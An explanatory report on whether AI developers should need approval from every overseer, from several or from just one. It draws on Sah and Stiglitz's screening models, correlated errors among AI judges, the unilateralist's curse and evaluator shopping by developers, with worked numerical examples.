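# Must every AI overseer approve, or is one enough? Conjunctive and disjunctive approval compared

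## When every overseer must approve and when one is enough

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system, or the company that builds it, is safe and lawful enough to go ahead. Several institutions often check the same developer, and their verdicts must be combined into one decision. The developer may need approval from all of them or from only one. If five evaluators' skill and strictness stay fixed, they will let through fewer systems, both dangerous and harmless, when all must approve than when one approval is enough. Requiring only one approval also gives the developer a reason to find out which evaluator is the most lenient.

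The overseers include both private and public institutions. Developers run their own assessment teams, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI firms, describes how its members bring in outside assessors where they think it appropriate. Specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, test models from outside the company. The United States has a government testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the European Union, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has enacted a pilot for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that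 a government licenses to assess AI developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists other proposals, including a single independent testing body, a government agency that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside the companies. Courts also get involved, usually after some harm has occurred.

### The rules and the errors

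Here, an overseer is an institution whose verdict counts towards permission, and the applicant is the firm that wants the permission. Under conjunctive approval, every overseer must approve, so any one of them can block permission. Under disjunctive approval, one overseer's approval is enough. Threshold approval requires at least k of n overseers to approve, for instance two of three. It is the same as conjunctive approval when k equals n and disjunctive approval when k equals one.

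An overseer can approve an unsafe system (a false approval) or reject a safe one (a false rejection). Requiring more approvals from the same group of overseers makes false approvals rarer and false rejections more common.

Economists analysed this trade-off in firms long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two kinds of two-member organisation that screen investment projects. In a hierarchy, both members must accept a project. In a polyarchy, either member can accept it, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. The hierarchy rejects more good projects, and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. Their decisions differ only when the members disagree about a project, so one approval should be enough if such projects are worth having on average, and both members should have to approve if they lose money on average.

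Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the committee that accepts a project when at least k of its n members do. They call rejecting a good project a Type I error and accepting a bad one a Type II error. These labels are easy to mix up, because someone who treats approval as a positive test result would swap them. The political scientist Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, applied the same two errors to public agencies, using NASA before and after the loss of Challenger as the case.

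### Series and parallel

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have terms for these arrangements, but the terms cause confusion when other people borrow them. If an applicant must pass one gate and then another, it is natural to say the approvals are "in series", which many people associate with fragility because a chain fails when any link fails. Permission is fragile in this way, since one refusal is enough to block it. But adding gates makes the system better at catching danger, because the gates act as redundant detectors, any one of which can stop the system.

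Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide to industrial shutdown systems, describes two sensors that each control a switch in a plant that runs only while current flows. With the switches in series, either sensor can cut the current and stop the plant. In the guide's worked example, adding the second switch in series lowers the probability that the system fails to act on a real danger from 3.3% to 0.14%, but doubles the rate of needless shutdowns. With the switches in parallel, both must open to stop the plant. This almost eliminates needless shutdowns, but doubles the probability of missing a real danger from 3.3% to 6.6%.

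So far, "series" has meant the cautious arrangement. The international standard IEC 61508, quoted in Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, describes the same arrangement as "two channels connected in parallel". Both descriptions are correct because "series" refers to the wiring and "parallel" refers to detection, which fails only if both channels fail. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* draws a single pair of pipeline valves both ways, in parallel to analyze whether the flow will stop in an emergency and in series to analyze whether it will stop for no reason.

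Medical usage adds to the confusion because the words sometimes refer to timing. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, a study of tests for glanders in horses, uses "in parallel" to mean that one positive result is enough to call the animal infected, but *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* analyses a parallel protocol in which both results must be positive. The timing of the tests and the rule for combining their results are independent, and *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* sets out the combinations. A clinic can run the second test only after a positive, or only after a negative, or run both together and then require either two positives or one. An AI developer's two overseers could likewise review at the same time or one after the other under any of the rules. Sah and Stiglitz make the same point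 about a hierarchy and a unanimous committee, which accept the same projects. The hierarchy can require fewer reviews, because its upper level sees only what the lower level has approved.

Counting votes is safer than using the words "conjunctive" and "disjunctive", as long as it is clear whether the votes are to go ahead or to stop. If k of n overseers must approve, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block.

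| Rule | Approvals that permit | Refusals that block | Shutdown engineers' name | Sah and Stiglitz's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | all n | 1 | 1-out-of-n | hierarchy, or unanimous committee |
| Threshold | k | n − k + 1 | (n − k + 1)-out-of-n | committee |
| Disjunctive | 1 | all n | n-out-of-n | polyarchy |

A second detector helps only if it looks for the same danger and does not fail whenever the first one does. Overseers' tendency to be wrong about the same cases is called correlated error, and a modest amount of it removes much of the benefit. Analog Devices gives the example of two channels in which one failure in ten affects both. The second channel then makes the system about ten times safer, whereas a calculation that ignored the shared failures would give a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

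### A test for any arrangement

Almost any arrangement can be classified by asking what happens if one overseer refuses a system, and whether the applicant can then take the same system to another. If the refusal ends the matter, approval is conjunctive. If another overseer's approval overrides it, approval is disjunctive. If the refusal counts but enough other approvals can outvote it, there is a threshold. If the refusal has no effect, the overseer is only an adviser, whatever its title. The test specifies the same system because oversight is meant to get developers to repair faults and reapply.

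A company safety board might review a model before a government test. Approval is conjunctive if either body can stop the release, but an organisation chart doesn't show whether both have that power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, observed that the framework's central element is a compulsory test by CAISI before release, but that CAISI could not block deployment and developers could ship anyway if it missed a deadline. Under those terms, neither a government refusal nor a missed deadline would legally prevent release. The only binding approval would be the board's, and only if the chief executive could not overrule it. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, describes a version in which CAISI would decide whether a model is safe to release. That would give the government a veto, even with the two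 reviews in the same order.

A developer that must hire one of five licensed evaluators can try the other four if the first refuses, so approval is disjunctive unless another rule makes the first refusal final. Connecticut's pilot is similar. The state may approve up to five verifiers, and in the bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), each prospective verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. The analysis describes no bar on approaching a second verifier after the first has refused. The benefit of a certificate is modest, though, since it serves as evidence in some private lawsuits and no company needs one to release a model.

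Two regulators with different subjects, such as privacy and product safety, are harder to classify. The applicant needs approval from both, so the arrangement is conjunctive, but neither regulator backs up the other. Only the privacy regulator looks for privacy violations, and if it misses one, the safety regulator will not catch it. The applicant faces two vetoes and two chances of a false rejection, while only one regulator checks for each kind of danger. Counting vetoes can therefore overstate the protection a set of regulators provides.

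When a model is sold in two countries, whether one approval is enough depends on where the harm would fall. A refusal in one country closes that market and leaves the other open. If the danger is local, such as bad medical advice to local patients, each country has one overseer of its own. If the danger crosses borders, as with a model that helps users break into computers anywhere, one country's approval may be enough to expose both, and the arrangement is disjunctive for that danger even though neither government agreed to such a rule. Commercial pressure can make approval conjunctive instead, because a developer that wants both markets but will build only one version has to satisfy both regulators. Governments can also officially adopt a disjunctive rule by recognising each other's certificates. The EU does this with notified bodies, private certifiers that a member state designates and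 whose certificates are valid across the Union.

Real arrangements often mix the rules, and the test must then be applied to each layer separately. Sah and Stiglitz describe a "polyarchy of hierarchies", in which a project needs approval from at least one of several units, and every level within that unit must agree. The structure is reversed when a developer must pass both an evaluator it picks from five and a binding government test. Both stages are required, but one evaluator's approval is enough for the first, so shopping among evaluators gets the developer past only that stage.

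### When one required approval becomes a choice among many

The wording of a law may not show whether its rule is disjunctive. Suppose a statute forbids the release of a model without a certificate from a licensed evaluator, and the government licenses five. If the government assigns one by lot, the applicant faces a single overseer, whose refusal is final. But if the applicant may choose, the same statute creates a disjunctive rule, because release is lawful whenever any of the five would approve. A developer that knows the evaluators well will go straight to the most lenient one, so the files will show only one application and one approval. The second question of the test therefore has to cover the options the applicant had at the start, as well as those left after a refusal.

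Suppose five evaluators measure risk identically but accept different maximum chances of a serious accident, namely one, two, three, four and five in ten thousand. If all five must approve, the working limit is one in ten thousand. If three of the five must approve, it is three. If one evaluator is picked by lot, the limit averages three but can be anything from one to five. If the applicant picks the evaluator, it is five, even though no evaluator is corrupt or mistaken. Overseers who do make mistakes need a fuller model, but this example already shows that letting applicants choose replaces the typical standard with the loosest one available.

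Some proposals explicitly require approval from only one overseer. In the policy writer Dean Ball's plan, as *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises it, a developer gains protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse if it meets "at least one such standard" from a set of licensed private bodies. Other proposals are disjunctive only in effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and AI Frontiers points out that the developer would typically choose the IVO under such schemes. Vague standards give developers more choice because evaluators have more room to differ. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a paper on auditing search results, describes how auditors' discretion over ambiguous rules creates a market in which platforms have an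 incentive to choose auditors based on the benchmarks those auditors use.

The size of the effect depends on whether there is a real choice of overseer. If five overseers hold licences but four lack the staff to test a large model, only one can review it. A disjunctive rule can also become nearly conjunctive in practice if overseers hear of each other's refusals and routinely follow them.

The practice has different names in different fields. Opinion shopping is choosing or changing an auditor to get a more favourable opinion, and evaluator shopping is the same thing with an AI evaluator. Forum shopping is choosing the court or other deciding body most likely to rule in one's favour. Regulatory arbitrage is arranging a firm's location, legal form or activity so that lighter rules apply. Applicants can do all of these without any overseer changing its standards. If overseers or jurisdictions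 respond by lowering their standards to attract applicants, the result is a race to the bottom.

### Who selects, who pays and who learns of a refusal

The approval rule doesn't determine who selects the overseers, and a conjunctive rule is no safeguard if the applicant picked everyone on the panel. An applicant can do this without a formal power to appoint. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and evaluators without access can't evaluate them.

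Who pays the evaluator is a separate question from who chooses it. A government could assign the evaluator and bill the developer, or the developer could choose and a common fund could pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are so small that they could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that such dependence makes the evaluation less valuable to everyone else who relies on it. Fees probably do the most damage when the developer also chooses the evaluator, because it can then threaten to take its business elsewhere.

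It also matters whether refusals are disclosed. An applicant that can hide a refusal can present its fifth attempt as its first, and neither the next overseer nor the public has any reason to look harder. An applicant can do the same with a single overseer and many attempts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before the company released Llama 4. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the FRONTIER Act would have the verifier send its assessment to the developer and the government simultaneously every six months. A developer might still replace a strict verifier, but the government would already have that verifier's findings.

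## Models of honest overseers who make mistakes

The five evaluators in the earlier example measured risk identically and differed only in strictness. Real overseers also make mistakes. One might run the wrong test and miss a dangerous capability, while another might take a fluke result as a sign of danger and block a harmless system. Economists and philosophers have worked out how such mistakes combine under each approval rule, assuming that every overseer is honest and does better than chance.

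### From one overseer's mistakes to a panel's

In the basic model of Sah and Stiglitz, an overseer is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. It reports only yes or no, even if it knows more. All overseers are equally able and make mistakes independently. The applicant does not choose which overseer to approach, and no overseer checks less carefully because others will also check. Sah and Stiglitz call conjunctive approval a hierarchy and disjunctive approval a polyarchy.

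Let p be the probability that one overseer approves a particular system. If all n overseers must approve, the probabilities multiply and the system passes with probability pⁿ. If one approval is enough, the system fails only when all n refuse, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a threshold of k, one adds up the probabilities of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. There are C(n, j) ways to pick which j of the n overseers approve, and each has probability pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The probability of passing is therefore

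Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

Setting k to n or to 1 gives back the two simpler formulas.

Suppose each of three overseers independently approves safe systems with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.2. All three approve an unsafe system with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Exactly two can approve it in three ways, each with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, so at least two approve it with probability 3 × 0.032 + 0.008 = 0.104. At least one approves it with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The same steps with 0.9 in place of 0.2 give the figures for safe systems.

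| Rule | Unsafe systems passed | Safe systems passed |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| All three must approve | 0.008 | 0.729 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.972 |
| Any one of three | 0.488 | 0.999 |

Requiring two of three approvals produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single overseer. Requiring only one approval, or all three, reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and both effects grow with the size of the panel. With ten such overseers, requiring only one approval would pass 89% of unsafe systems, and requiring all ten would block 65% of safe ones.

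### Which rule costs least

The choice among the rules also depends on how common unsafe systems are and how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. Suppose one system in ten is unsafe, so 10,000 applications include 9,000 safe systems and 1,000 unsafe ones. The three rules give different results only when the overseers disagree.

About 243 of the safe systems and 384 of the unsafe ones would get exactly one approval. Requiring two of three approvals instead of any one blocks both groups, which prevents 384 false approvals but causes 243 false rejections. This is worthwhile if a false approval is more than 243/384, or about 0.63, times as bad as a false rejection. Another 2,187 safe systems and 96 unsafe ones would get exactly two approvals, so requiring all three is worthwhile only if a false approval is more than 2,187/96, or about 23, times as bad as a false rejection.

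So requiring one approval out of three is best when the cost ratio is below about 0.63, requiring two is best between there and about 23, and requiring all three is best above that. Few people would put the ratio below 0.63 for a seriously dangerous AI system. It probably exceeds 23 for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not for one that might give poor tax advice.

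The cutoffs also depend on the mix of applicants. If only one system in a hundred is unsafe, they rise to about 7 and 250, because most of the additional refusals are then of safe systems. If half are unsafe, they fall to about 0.07 and 2.5. Sah and Stiglitz prove in their 1988 paper that, in general, a committee should require more approvals when the pool of projects is worse. An overseer who sees only systems that have already passed a good internal review therefore has less reason to insist on unanimity than one who sees every system.

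With two overseers there is only one kind of split, and the comparison reduces to an inequality. Let α be the share of good projects, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that one overseer approves each kind. Sah and Stiglitz show that one approval should be enough when

αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂).

Each side is half the expected gain or loss from projects with split verdicts. With the numbers above, but two overseers instead of three, one approval is enough until a false approval is about five times as bad as a false rejection. If good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally, the condition becomes p₁ + p₂ < 1, so one approval should be enough when the overseers are strict, and both should have to approve when they are lax. In the example, p₁ + p₂ is 1.1, so the overseers are slightly lax.

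Sah and Stiglitz leaned towards the polyarchy, at least for economic systems. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984, published as a journal article in 1986), they let each decision-maker choose how promising a project must look before approving it. A firm in a polyarchy should set a higher bar than an office in a hierarchy, because nobody will check its approvals and another firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. In a case they solve in full, with gains equal to losses, the polyarchy earns more whenever good projects are in the minority. Its firms then set the bar so high that no bad project gets through. Sah and Stiglitz found this case more realistic because they thought bad ideas usually outnumber good ones.

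That result qualifies the worked example, where the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.2 under every rule. If overseers become much stricter when their approval is final, disjunctive approval is less dangerous than the 0.488 suggests. But the firms in the model bear the losses from their own mistakes, which gives them a reason to be strict. An AI evaluator usually wouldn't bear the losses from an accident, and one that competes for applicants has a reason to be more lenient instead. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that because each firm chooses how strict to be to maximise its own profit, the result can fall short of the best joint choice.

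### How many overseers, and how many must agree

A larger panel should require more approvals, but the requirement should grow more slowly than the panel. Sah and Stiglitz find that if overseers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, the required number should rise by about one for every two members added. Under the same condition, they find that the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the panel grows or as its members judge projects more accurately. A simple majority is exactly right if approving every project unscreened would also neither gain nor lose anything on average.

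*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah 1991) gives an exact formula for the best threshold. Applied to the worked example with a cost ratio of 100, it requires approval from three of three overseers, four of five, or five of seven. Requiring four of five passes 0.7% of unsafe systems and 92% of safe ones, whereas unanimity among three passes 0.8% and 73%. The larger panel does better on both errors even though it tolerates a refusal. Unanimity among all five would be best only at a cost ratio above about 460. So if there is money to hire more overseers, being strict does not necessarily require giving each one a veto.

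The larger panel requires two more reviews of every system. At a cost ratio of 100, it saves about 18% of the cost of a false rejection per application, so the extra reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than about 9% of a false rejection. Sah and Stiglitz treat the cost of reviewing as the main limit on a panel's size. When reviewing gets more expensive, the best committee has fewer members and requires fewer approvals, and the number of members falls by more than the number of approvals required.

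Reviewing in sequence reduces the number of reviews, because a hierarchy stops at the first refusal and a polyarchy at the first approval. In the example, the average falls from three reviews per application to about 2.6 when all must approve and 1.2 when one approval is enough. The conjunctive rule saves few reviews because most systems are safe and go through nearly every stage. It also takes longest on the projects it approves, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay makes a project worth less and may let competitors get ahead. They find that a better pool of projects calls for fewer levels in a hierarchy and more units in a polyarchy.

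With enough overseers, screening could be almost perfect. Suppose each overseer approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and a system needs approval from half of them. With thousands of overseers, this rule would approve nearly every safe system and reject nearly every unsafe one. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that only the cost of decision-making prevents such accurate screening. The result depends entirely on the assumption that the overseers' mistakes are independent.

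### Overseers who make the same mistakes

Overseers who trained in the same places, run the same benchmarks and rely on the same company documents will tend to miss the same dangers. A simple way to add this to the example is to assume that in half of all cases the three overseers share a single verdict, which is as reliable as one overseer's. In the other half they judge independently, as before.

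The chance that all three approve an unsafe system is then half of 0.2 plus half of 0.008, or 0.104, which is thirteen times the earlier figure and no better than requiring approval from two of three independent overseers. The chance that at least one approves it falls from 0.488 to 0.344, because overseers who share a verdict give the applicant only one chance. For safe systems, the pass rate rises from 0.729 to 0.815 when all must approve and falls from 0.999 to 0.950 when any one may. Sharing verdicts brings the results of every rule closer to those of a single overseer, so a conjunctive rule loses much of its protection against unsafe systems, and a disjunctive rule loses much of its ability to pass safe systems that one overseer would wrongly reject.

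The cutoffs stay at 0.63 and 23 because both rules give the same result when all three overseers share a verdict. Only the independent half of the cases affects the choice between rules, so the choice matters half as much. Other patterns of shared error do move the cutoffs, as the evidence from AI judges below shows.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, expresses the loss as an effective number of judges. If the lasting biases of k judges have correlation ρ, averaging their scores removes bias about as well as averaging the scores of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. In the half-shared example, the correlation between verdicts is 0.5, so by the same formula the three overseers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

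Judges' decisions also vary by chance, and extra judges help with that. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that in both years, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. With that much noise, a second committee is a valuable check. But if both committees had the same mistaken taste, their agreement on a paper would be weak evidence of its quality, and the experiment can't detect such a bias.

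The best measurements of shared error come from AI models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, but if the judges had been equally accurate and independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. The figure of 2.2 may not apply to safety testing, because the questions included many on which people disagree and the models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. But the results show that models from different companies can share many errors.

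Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested Sah and Stiglitz's rules with 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. Asking the same model again gave almost no new information. Li and Hai infer a score behind each vote, and these scores had a correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. If each overseer alone passes 20% of unsafe systems, Li and Hai's formula implies that at this correlation a majority vote would still pass about 14%, however many overseers of the same kind were added.

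Li and Hai also found that choosing the threshold according to how harmful each of the two errors is reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with always using a majority, even when the calculation assumed independence. Accounting for correlations raised the reduction to about 16% and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighing the harm of each error, which Sah and Stiglitz's simpler model already does. The independent model was much worse at predicting how large the losses would be.

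They also show theoretically that if overseers share errors more on unsafe systems than on safe ones, a unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than a divided one. Suppose the three overseers judge safe systems independently but share a verdict on nine in ten unsafe ones. Of 10,000 systems, about 6,561 safe and 181 unsafe ones would get three approvals, or roughly 36 safe systems for every unsafe one. About 2,187 safe and 10 unsafe ones would get exactly two approvals, or roughly 228 to one. The single refusal is reassuring because it shows that the overseers reached their verdicts separately. This result requires a rather lopsided pattern of error, and it does not justify preferring systems that an overseer has refused. But it is a reason to find out why overseers agree before treating their agreement as proof of safety.

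### The unilateralist's curse

So far each overseer has sorted systems into two kinds. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) let the harm vary in size and consider actors who need no one's permission to act. Each actor wants what is best for everyone and estimates the value of an initiative. Since any one of them can launch it alone, it goes ahead whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the value. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

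"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many people could have done the same, and it took only one. The rabbits became the country's most hated pest. Austin needn't have been selfish or unusually careless for this to happen, and the curse doesn't require people to be too optimistic on average.

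In the mathematical version, the initiative has a true value V, and each of N actors sees V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, a single actor wrongly favours a harmful initiative with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. This is the disjunctive formula, but the chance of a mistake now depends on how harmful the initiative is. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one actor would go ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 58% of the time. At a true value of −3, at least one of five would go ahead less than 1% of the time. The curse is worst for initiatives whose harm is small compared with the uncertainty about them, which can include catastrophic ones if the uncertainty is also enormous.

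The curse also applies in reverse, to vetoes. If any one of five actors can block an initiative whose true value is +1, someone will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes. The curse is therefore an argument both against letting any one actor launch an initiative and against letting any one actor block it. A majority vote among the five would launch the harmful initiative only about 3% of the time and block the beneficial one about as often.

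### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act or block alone, until the group no longer has a bias in either direction. They suggest several ways to do this, the most obvious of which is to share evidence and reasoning first. Sharing can resolve some disagreements, but the actors may not know who the others are, and the evidence may be dangerous to spread, as with research that could help make a weapon. Sometimes people still disagree after they have heard everything.

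Another remedy requires no communication. Before acting, each person supposes that everyone else has decided against the initiative, and estimates its value on that assumption. In the paper's standard case, each actor should go ahead only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. With four actors and a true value of −1, this rule reduces the chance of a mistaken launch from about 50% to 9%. An initiative worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz had found much the same three decades earlier, concluding that firms in a polyarchy should set a higher bar. The calculation is hard in practice because it depends on how many others could act and how independent their judgments are.

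The opposite advice, for an overseer with one of several vetoes, is worrying for safety. The overseer would have to approve some systems it thinks mildly harmful, on the grounds that it is probably the most pessimistic of the group. That is sensible if the others have assessed the system independently. But if they have all relied on the same flawed test, the pessimist may be the only one that has noticed the problem, and approving the system would discard the panel's best information.

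The other remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought." People can obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think they would win such a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975. But existing laws can recreate the curse at a higher level. If each country decides for itself, the initiative will go ahead wherever the government is most optimistic.

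Voting requires deciding who gets a vote. Restricting the vote to those who could carry out the initiative can skew the result, because people who thought the initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the means. It also excludes everyone else who would live with the consequences. A vote among the companies able to train a dangerous AI model would have both problems.

A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds examples including Ignaz Semmelweis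 and Harriet Tubman, and argues that friends, employers and governments already punish dissent so heavily that a principle of conformity would just slow progress.

A list of heroes is weak evidence, for the reason Bostrom and colleagues give. The point about existing pressure is stronger, and they largely concede that if other forces already hold people back too much, the curse may have done some good by pushing the other way. Sah makes a related case for second chances when an idea is unfamiliar. Two journals rejected Black and Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options before one of them reversed its decision, and a profession with a single journal might have lost it. All of this favours disjunctive rules where mistakes do little harm and successes are very valuable, and so does the cost ratio in the worked example. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the model assumes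 shared aims. Ellsberg and the officials who kept quiet may have wanted different things, and in that case nobody's estimate needs correcting.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for further tests, even if most rivals would drop it, because later stages exist to catch the danger. A lenient first check does little harm when strict ones follow. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where there are no such checks, or where nobody designed them for the danger in question. He lists rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future artificial intelligence in all three categories.

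## Models of applicants who choose their overseer

In the models so far, the applicant had no say in who reviewed its system. A developer that can choose its overseer may benefit in three ways, which discussions of shopping often conflate.

The developer can pick the most lenient of several fixed standards, as in the earlier example of five evaluators with different risk limits. This works only if the overseers differ and the developer knows how they differ.

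A developer can try another overseer after a refusal that nobody else hears about. This can work even if all the overseers are equally strict, because they may make different mistakes. An overseer that passes 20% of unsafe systems will pass some that another has just refused, unless all overseers make exactly the same mistakes.

An applicant who chooses its overseer can also benefit when overseers lower their standards to win business, which they may do for reasons other than money. Reilly and Klerman (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges want more cases for prestige, local benefits or re-election. These judges have a reason to make the law friendlier to plaintiffs, because plaintiffs choose the court.

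Publishing refusals discourages secret retries, but it can't stop a developer from going straight to the most lenient evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random prevents this and removes the reward for leniency, since a lenient evaluator gets no more work than a strict one. But the developer can still retry if it can quietly ask for a second draw after a refusal.

### What a certificate is worth

Someone deciding whether to use a certified system needs to know how likely it is to be unsafe. The earlier figures instead gave the share of unsafe systems that each rule would pass. Suppose again that each overseer independently approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and that 1,000 of 10,000 systems are unsafe. A single review certifies 8,100 safe systems and 200 unsafe ones, so 2.4% of certified systems are unsafe.

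| Route to a certificate | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified | Chance that a certified system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 8,100 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Up to three overseers, tried in secret | 8,991 | 488 | 5.1% |
| Up to ten overseers, tried in secret | 9,000 | 893 | 9.0% |
| All three overseers must approve | 6,561 | 8 | 0.12% |

With more tries, the figure approaches 10%, the share of unsafe systems among all applicants. At that limit, the certificate gives no information about whether a system is safe. The table assumes that a refused developer resubmits the system unchanged.

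The 5.1% average combines groups with very different rates. Among systems approved at the first attempt, 2.4% are unsafe, compared with 16% at the second and 61% at the third, because by then most of the safe systems have already passed. A user who knew the history would avoid the third group, but all the certificates look the same. Secret retries also make the lack of a certificate more informative. After one attempt, 47% of the systems without a certificate are unsafe, and after three attempts, 98% are.

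Shared mistakes limit what a developer can gain by retrying. In the earlier variation where the three overseers share a verdict half the time, the chance that a certified system is unsafe falls from 5.1% to 3.9%.

A lenient evaluator can do as much damage as retries. If one evaluator approves 95% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, and every developer goes straight to it, about 4.5% of certified systems are unsafe. None of them has an earlier refusal to disclose. If the other two evaluators loosen their standards to match, and developers also secretly try up to three evaluators, the figure rises to 8.0%.

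Retries can also distort a score from a single evaluator. In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, each benchmark result includes random error, and the published score is the developer's highest so far. Even if a model does not change, the best of ten results will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The simulation has only one evaluator, so it does not test what happens when developers can choose between evaluators.

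### Users who know which overseers are strict

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) drops the assumption made so far that users treat every certificate alike. The owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, and certifiers differ in how much they favour owners over users. The certifier studies the product, decides whether to endorse it, and may demand a lower price or a design change. Users then decide whether to adopt. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement makes users more willing to adopt it or to pay more for it.

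The running example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose users think an unsafe system does 30 times as much harm as a safe one does good. They will adopt a system only if, among systems with the same record and certificate, there are more than 30 safe ones for each unsafe one. Users can see the developer's record, and depending on that record, one system in twenty, one in ten or one in four is unsafe. The table shows the number of safe systems for each unsafe one.

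| Unsafe share in the developer's group | No certificate | Lenient evaluator | Ordinary evaluator | All three ordinary evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in twenty | 19 | 45 | 86 | 1,731 |
| One in ten | 9 | 21 | 41 | 820 |
| One in four | 3 | 7 | 14 | 273 |

A developer with a good record needs only the lenient evaluator. One with an average record has to go to an ordinary evaluator, even though it is more likely to be refused there. A developer with a poor record can persuade users only by submitting to all three evaluators, so it chooses conjunctive approval even though nobody requires it.

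Lerner and Tirole also conclude that, in general, sponsors of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that among bodies that set technical standards, those friendlier to sponsors tended to attract higher-quality standards and demand fewer concessions. An evaluator whose approved systems rarely cause accidents may therefore be lenient but have good applicants.

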